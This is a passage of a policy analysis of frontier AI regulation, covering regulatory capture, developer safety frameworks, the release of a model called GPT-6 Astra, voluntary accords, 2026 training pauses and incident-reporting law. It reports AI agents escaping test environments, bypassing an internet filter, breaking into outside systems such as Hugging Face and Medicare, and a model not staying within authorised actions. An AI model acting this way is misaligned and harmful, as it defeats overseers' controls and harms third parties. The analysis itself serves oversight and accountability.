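The last objection is about legitimacy. People who never chose to build frontier models would suffer if one caused a catastrophe, so they have a claim to a say in the rules. If companies write those rules, the public may reject even good ones. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, accepts part of this objection. At the launch of a set of industry-backed principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, he said that the deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone",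 The National reported.

Olson wrote in September that distrust would probably delay oversight, even though four leading developers had just endorsed a possible pause. But an elected legislature can take a company's draft, hear its critics, rewrite it and vote on it. The result is the legislature's law, and voters can hold its members to account, which they can't do with a company that decides for itself how much risk to accept.

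### Evidence of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Later writers widened the idea of regulatory capture to include rules that are too weak. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence on policymakers that produces a policy against the public interest, so successful lobbying for a good law does not count.

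Both conditions are hard to establish. The interviewees in the study named 14 different goals when asked what AI regulation should achieve in the public interest. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which currently mattered most.

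| Channel of influence | Example | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some risks and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding university research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about a model | 9 |
| Status | Presenting industry engineers as the only real experts | 7 |
| Media capture | Paying for sponsored articles | 7 |

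Despite these numbers, most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. The table may have prompted some answers, and the sample was neither random nor balanced by people from the companies. The counts show which channels outsiders noticed before any US state had a frontier AI law, but not how often those channels worked.

Wei and colleagues also gathered figures on lobbying. In the United States, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them. In Europe, industry accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that high-level Commission members held in 2023. Companies had far more access than anyone else, but these figures don't measure what companies gained from it. The figures also predate all the American state laws on frontier developers now in force.

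In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, used lobbying papers and interviews with participants to examine access to the drafting of the EU Code of Practice. They objected that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups had only large online meetings with little room for discussion. Their complaint about unequal access is convincing, but it is harder to trace particular changes in the text to the workshops.

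Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to count instances of capture. They compiled 27 patterns of capture from earlier research and news reports, then searched for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common involved either claims that regulation stifles innovation or companies breaking or stretching laws, such as those on copyright and privacy.

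Those numbers depend heavily on what journalists covered, and events where governments negotiate with companies will produce many stories about influence. The count also includes attempts that may have failed. A company that publicly argues against red tape is taking part in politics. Under the two-part definition, it has captured a regulator only if its argument leads to a worse policy.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through public comments alone by controlling the information regulators receive. Business comments cited less evidence than others, so companies were not overwhelming agencies with research. But influence is easiest to see in the public record, and the channels that worried the interviewees most, such as private meetings and control of the agenda, would not appear there.

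### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In one well-documented case, the US aviation regulator let a company make decisions on its behalf. US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to authorise a manufacturer's employees to certify that parts of an aircraft meet the agency's rules. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

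An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated about a third of the plane's certification plans to Boeing and eventually nearly nine in ten.

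The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator test, whereas safety assessments assumed about four. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the result. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

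Boeing was competing with Airbus for orders, and it employed the people who certified the plane for the FAA. An AI developer that tests its own model against its own framework has a similar conflict of interest, and the authorities likewise depend on what the company tells them.

In other ways the FAA was much better equipped than any AI regulator. It had detailed technical standards, decades of accident data and the power to withhold approval from an aircraft. SB 53 gives California no such power over models. A California developer also has more freedom over its standards than Boeing had, because it largely writes the framework against which it judges itself, whereas Boeing had to meet standards that the FAA had adopted.

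The FAA has relied on delegation for decades, and US air travel became very safe over that time, so the crashes don't prove that delegation always fails. Congress kept the system after the crashes, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with their work. For AI, the case counts most strongly against letting developers decide whether they have complied, unless someone outside the company knows enough to overrule them. It is less relevant to letting them comment on draft rules.

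### Safeguards

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy for capture that they called tripartism. A regulator and a firm that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, which saves both of them trouble, but their familiarity also makes it easier for the firm to capture the regulator. To stop the regulator from quietly overlooking breaches, Ayres and Braithwaite would add a public-interest group that could see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and take the firm to court if the regulator doesn't.

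Under SB 53, outside groups can read the published frameworks but not the summaries of risks from internal models, and they can't sue under the Act. The drafting of the EU Code came closer to giving them a direct role in writing the rules, though only in the working groups.

Somebody must also choose the group. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted groups to compete for the role, so that a rival could replace one that had grown too close to the firm. There may be few suitable candidates in AI. According to Olson, many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models for their analysis. Critics also point to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Such ties would make it hard to persuade a competitor that the group was neutral, even though they don't prove bias. Companies that use AI might also want the role, but they have their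 own commercial interests. The government would have to vet the group's members, since they would see secrets such as the results of tests on biological weapons.

Publishing the contacts between officials and companies would be cheaper. US agencies already post most of the comments they receive, which allowed Tran and colleagues to count them. Private meetings are harder to track. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed had attended dinners that stretched the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition". Most of the experts they interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence.

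A list of meetings would show who had access, but officials would also have to publish the wording each party proposed and explain what they did with it to show who had influence. An acknowledgement alone is weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text in roughly two-thirds of the cases in which they cited a comment.

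Governments can also restrict moves between regulators and companies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, point out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that capture can happen through overlapping professional networks as well as bribes. One example from the interview study is Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have benefited the company. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a mandatory waiting period before former regulators can work for companies they regulated. But people with technical skills may avoid government jobs that limit where they can work next.

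Such a rule would not reach everyone who shapes policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, and he headed the Carnegie Endowment until July 2026. From January he also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent four-person body meant to hold the company to its public-benefit mission (Business Standard, *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*). Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). On 10 November, Carnegie published its guide to SB 53, with Cuéllar among its 13 authors. The National still identified him as holding the Anthropic post in December.

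A note to the author list of the guide by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues discloses that Cuéllar completed his work on the guide at Carnegie and is now at Anthropic. The note doesn't mention the trust, on which he served during his last months at Carnegie. None of this is evidence of misconduct, or that his ties to Anthropic affected the guide.

A waiting period for regulators would not have applied to him, because Carnegie is a think tank, not a regulator. Extending the rule to think tanks would shrink an already small pool of experts. Disclosure suits such cases better, and readers could judge more for themselves if it included dates and covered advisory and board positions as well as jobs.

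Publicly funded expertise would do most to weaken the case for relying on developers, because that case rests on officials' lack of expertise. Wei and colleagues suggest full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which CAISI is part, better pay for regulators, and computing power for academics. One interviewee said that some government roles currently have no funding or need outside funding, which companies can provide. Another said that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That may reflect good judgement, but this explanation is more credible when companies aren't paying the experts' salaries.

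Even a well-staffed agency needs access to unreleased models, but a legal right to examine them may be of little use without funding.

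## How developers carry out the rules inside the company

Few authorities can examine a model before its release, so a developer's own staff are usually the first people to apply the rules to it. Following their company's safety framework, they choose the tests, interpret the results and advise on whether the model is safe enough to release. The current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out roughly the same steps but assign the final decision to different people.

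### From a risk to a release decision

Developers first list the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet SB 53 and the EU Code, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar list and adds models that can speed up AI research. The thresholds in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and automated research. None concerns cyberattacks, though Anthropic uses separate documents to handle legal duties that go beyond the policy.

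Each company then defines how capable a model must be before the company needs to act on a risk. For biological weapons, OpenAI uses three tiers. A Tier 1 model adds little to what a search engine offers, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives people with basic training real help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A Tier 3 model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make one without human help if someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

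Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. The lower one also concerns people with basic training, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model reaches the higher one if it could replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to design a weapon as destructive as Covid-19.

Developers then test the model. They can't ask a novice to build a weapon, so they measure a related skill, such as how well the model finds the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. OpenAI accepts that such tests can help show that a model is below a threshold but can't prove that it has crossed one. Its staff therefore also consult experts, have people try to misuse the model, and reach what the company calls a "holistic judgment".

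Google DeepMind adds an alert threshold below each critical level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. Staff then analyse the model more closely and plan a response. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also allows a company to respond to an alert by making the next one harder to trigger.

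A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. Anthropic promises to guard against novices seeking weapons by filtering requests and answers, checking users exempt from the filters, rewarding outsiders who find ways around them, and protecting the weights from theft. OpenAI will not deploy a model unless its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It doesn't give a number for "acceptable", and Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

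At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are told afterwards, and must approve the decision only if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company records why it considers the risk acceptable. An analysis of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found its new governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

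The last step is to publish reports on the models. OpenAI writes a report on each model and usually releases details in a system card, a public account of the model's tests. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a much more capable model. At least 200 employees see each report without redactions. Outside experts have to review a report only if the trust asks them to, or if a model can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

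### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also has an older framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it used to make decisions about GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

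After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, moved the model to isolated test environments and expanded its monitoring. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

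Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations. It split access as a safeguard, so the public version refuses advanced hacking requests and only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities. OpenAI published its evaluations under the Preparedness Framework.

The threshold affected how OpenAI handled Astra. OpenAI acted on a suspicion and restricted its own researchers as well as its customers. But it went from the first warning to a release in four weeks, and OpenAI alone decided that the safeguards were good enough. The framework does not forbid a release even when a model is rated Critical.

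### The Midas Project's allegation

On 14 September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and Astra, without publishing the risk tiers described in its newer Frontier Governance Framework. The most serious gap was loss of control. OpenAI did apply its older framework to these models, but that framework has no category for loss of control, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment only two months earlier.

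OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

For cyberattacks, the complaint is mostly about form, because OpenAI describes Tier 3 in nearly the same words as its Critical rating, so a reader can work out Astra's tier. The complaint about loss of control is harder to dismiss. In the newer framework, OpenAI promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, which gives it some discretion. But it also wrote that it currently estimates how likely and how severe such harm would be.

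SB 53 requires a large developer's report on a new model to summarise the risk assessments the developer made under its framework. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed Astra for loss of control. If it made no such assessment, it seems to have departed from its own rules.

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity but released without certain extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI argued that its framework required these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that it didn't look ambiguous to him.

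As of early December 2026, neither complaint was known to have led to a ruling or to a lawsuit by California's Attorney General. A court could fine OpenAI up to $1 million per violation. Until a court takes up such a case, a company that wrote an unclear rule can also choose the interpretation that suits it.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

A developer can change its own rule if it finds the rule inconvenient. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the deadline to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work. The three-day delay did little harm, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, but a regulated company that misses a deadline normally can't extend it on its own authority.

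The revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026 went much further. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place, a rule it had described as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

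Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate AI research, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe, and it has to catch up with them.

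Anthropic argues that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the newest models. This is a serious argument, but acting on it removes the promise when it would matter most, because companies feel the strongest pressure to cut corners when a rival is close behind. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

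Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research, though it judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not. The revision came when the old rules were about to become more demanding. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid the threshold, and the revision also introduced the regular risk reports.

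Anthropic had published four further versions by July. In April it gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it changed the definition of the threshold for automated research. Under the new definition, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which would show up as faster overall progress. The duty to delay and the automatic outside review both depend on this threshold, so changing its definition can postpone both.

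Its competitors can also relax their own rules. Google DeepMind may accept a risk partly because other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. If each company lowers its standard when another does, the least careful company affects the standards of all of them.

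In the same rewrite, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The May 2026 framework includes harmful manipulation again, and its four categories match the four risks that the EU Code requires every signatory with a frontier model to assess. The Code thus led OpenAI to restore the category, although OpenAI has not yet defined any tiers for it.

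Under SB 53, a large developer can loosen its framework without any official's approval, as long as it publishes the change within 30 days. The EU Code doesn't require advance approval either, but it gives the AI Office more information it can use to challenge a weak version. A signatory must send the AI Office its updated framework within five business days and record what changed and why. At least once a year, the signatory must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework.

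These duties apply to the document a company uses to comply with the law, which may not be its best-known one. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets SB 53 through a separate compliance framework. The company can therefore weaken a promise in the policy without necessarily changing what California can enforce.

### The White House Accord and the Paris call

The Accord asks companies to add checks around whatever rules they have written. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

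1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the others and receives their reports.

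The third layer goes further than Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks only whether the company followed its procedures. A company could pass that check even if its controls don't stop a model from misbehaving. Under the Accord, the auditor should find out whether the controls work.

President Donald Trump called the Accord morally binding, but the signatories agreed only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

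It had no published timetable until 3 December, when officials met the companies and the White House announced dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for those controls |
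| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies say only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting by its date. They are also due to hire an auditor a month before they must have minimum standards, so the first auditors may start work with few standards to audit against. Both deadlines were still ahead in early December, so it was too early to tell how well the companies would meet them.

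France organised a wider pledge, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November. BetaKit counted six countries and ten companies as backers. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, which had both signed the Accord.

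The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and be able to shut their systems down. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the tests should cover both deliberate misuse and loss of control, and results that are not sensitive should go into a public directory. The directory would let outsiders compare companies, which is hard while each one reports in its own format. The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power.

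### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Developers' record on earlier promises gives some evidence of how they will carry out the rules. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring scheme based on these commitments to grade each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was only a little over half.

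The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores measure how far an outsider could confirm that a company had kept its word. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would therefore also have scored zero, and some secrecy about security is sensible.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or said which capabilities would make it pause development. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks could have scored 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall could have been avoided with methods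 already in use.

These criteria give higher scores to more detailed frameworks, which aren't necessarily safer. The study also predates the 2026 frameworks and measures what companies promised, whereas Wang and colleagues looked at whether companies could show they had kept their promises. A company can do well on Wang and colleagues' measure by promising little. This is one reason to be wary of high compliance figures under SB 53, where each company sets its own thresholds.

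### The pauses of 2026

Scores based on published documents may not reflect how a company acts when a rule conflicts with its interests. In 2026 several developers stopped work they wanted to continue, which is better evidence that internal rules can constrain them.

Besides the restrictions on Astra, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks in August. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

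Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

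These decisions slowed the companies down in a close race, so their internal controls are more than publicity. The shelved release is especially strong evidence of this, because OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following month on the basis of its own tests.

But most of the pauses came after agents had broken into or probed other organisations' systems, when the companies faced official investigations and bad press, so they might have paused even without a framework. The August restrictions on Astra are the clearest case of a company acting on a written threshold, because OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development once a model reached Critical. Anthropic's policy requires a delay in two situations, and its pause matched neither, but the policy also lets the company pause whenever it sees fit.

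The companies also decided when to resume. OpenAI said in September that it would do so once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no outsider had to agree. Its August pause ended within weeks, and Astra came out soon after. A tougher test would be a long pause, required by a threshold set in advance, while a competitor was about to overtake. Anthropic's policy no longer promises to pause in that situation.

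## Incident reports and whistleblowers

Frontier developers do most of their testing on private computers, so an authority usually learns of a problem only if somebody reports it. The report might come from the developer, one of its employees or, as with Hugging Face in July, whoever the model harmed. Incident-reporting laws require the developer to report problems, and whistleblower laws protect employees who report them when the company does not.

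The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that incident reports can also supply evidence for later rules. How much evidence governments get depends on what the law counts as an incident.

### What developers must report

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same way. There are four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury.
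- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the deception category applies before anyone has suffered harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition unless somebody got hurt. SB 53's whistleblower chapter, in the text that AGORA reproduces, uses a wider definition that includes thefts causing property damage, but that definition doesn't apply to the company's duty to report.

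In the EU AI Act, "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, including a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of model weights.

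| Rule | Who must be told | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 1 January 2027 |
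| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025 |

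The Illinois details come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before it was signed into law. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois Senate Democrats, the sponsor's party, confirm in *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that the signed law kept both deadlines.

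New York and Illinois give developers less time than California to report an incident, and they also count that time from a different point. In California, the period begins when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York wording quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it begins as soon as the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished.

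The state reports can be very short. A New York report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California requires the same four things. Companies may add what they learn later but don't have to. The EU Code calls for the chain of events, the harm and the company's response, and then updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident.

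SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only large developers can be fined under the Act for failing to do so. The engrossed Illinois bill has the same gap, and it would fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Large developers must send California summaries of internal risks every three months, unless they inform the state in writing of another "reasonable schedule". Officials could learn of a risk from these summaries before anything goes wrong, but only if the company has recognised it.

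### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July 2026, and the Politico report that Constantin cites found that the attack did not trigger it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the law's author, called its failure to cover the attack a mistake. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". LawAI is less certain, and says it is "far from clear" whether the law covered the attack.

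Whether the attack had to be reported depends on the deception category, since no death, injury or billion-dollar loss from it has come to light. The agents arguably subverted OpenAI's controls by leaving the test environment and messaging one another, which would support a duty to report. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking. SB 53 also lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the routes to catastrophic risk, and the agents did both.

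OpenAI could answer that breaking through a barrier is not the same as deceiving the people who built it, and that a break-in at one company falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Act doesn't define "deceptive techniques" or say how much extra risk is material, so either reading is possible.

SB 53's reporting duty exempts evaluations only in its deception category, and only when the test is meant to elicit deception. Mission Local describes the duty more narrowly, as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, which would exclude the attack.

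SB 53 covers models that are still being tested. It defines a frontier model by its training compute, whether or not the developer has released it, and the incident form must include a question about internal use. OpenAI's research model would therefore count if its training compute exceeded the threshold.

If the attack was reportable, OpenAI had 15 days after discovering it to report it. On 20 July, its investigators connected its agents to the attack, which would put the deadline at 4 August. OpenAI's timeline attributes the discovery to an internal alert on 19 July, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint's caption does not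 cite SB 53.

The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so they would have raised the same doubt about deception. If those laws had been in force and had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had to report it by 23 July, or by 22 July if the alert on 19 July had already given it reason to believe that an incident had occurred.

OpenAI told the public about the attack on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. A shorter deadline would not have helped California much, because most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the attack. The monitoring duty OpenAI proposed in August would do more to reduce that delay.

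The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident might cover the break-in as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights if the agents took personal data. KQED reported that when OpenAI came forward, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. The Code covers the break-in more clearly, because it expressly includes cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that must be reported within five days. OpenAI has signed the Code, so if the five days began on 20 July, its report would have been due by 25 July.

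Whether the EU duty covers a model still being tested is open to dispute. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exclusion would favour OpenAI in the case of the research model, which it built only for internal use. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, so providers have duties before release for models they intend to sell. The case for a duty is therefore stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released.

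Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a company blog post". He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business report (高, 2026). OpenAI may not have broken the Code, since it published its statement within the five days. But Benifei's complaint shows how little warning officials had, even though the reporting duty had applied for almost a year. The Commission could not yet enforce that duty.

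### The Australian Medicare case

OpenAI took longer to notify the government in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June 2026. OpenAI became aware of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later.

Those ten days would have been too long under most of the deadlines above. Even if OpenAI learned of the access on the last day of August, a 72-hour limit would have run out on 3 September and the Code's five-day limit on 5 September. OpenAI would have met California's 15-day limit only if it learned of the access on or after 26 August.

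But the deadlines apply only to incidents that fit the definitions, and access to health data that injures nobody would probably fall outside the state laws. The deadlines are also for reports to American or European authorities. Neither SB 53 nor the engrossed Illinois bill requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its model entered, unless that organisation is a suitable authority in an emergency. SB 53 lets California officials pass a report to the federal government or other state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or victims.

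In 2026, OpenAI and other companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had escaped their test environments and got into three outside organisations, Engadget reported.

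On 16 September, six days after notifying Australia, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This standard is better than the state definitions, which leave out most near misses, but it is voluntary and OpenAI can change it.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem before their company reports it. For example, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May. Whether a member of such a team could safely have told the state depends on their job and what they could show.

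SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and doesn't mention contractors or outside evaluators. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who came across the same evidence while building a product might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments, which also weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted.

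Covered employees can disclose evidence that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act, for instance by ignoring its own safety framework. They need reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, but they don't need proof.

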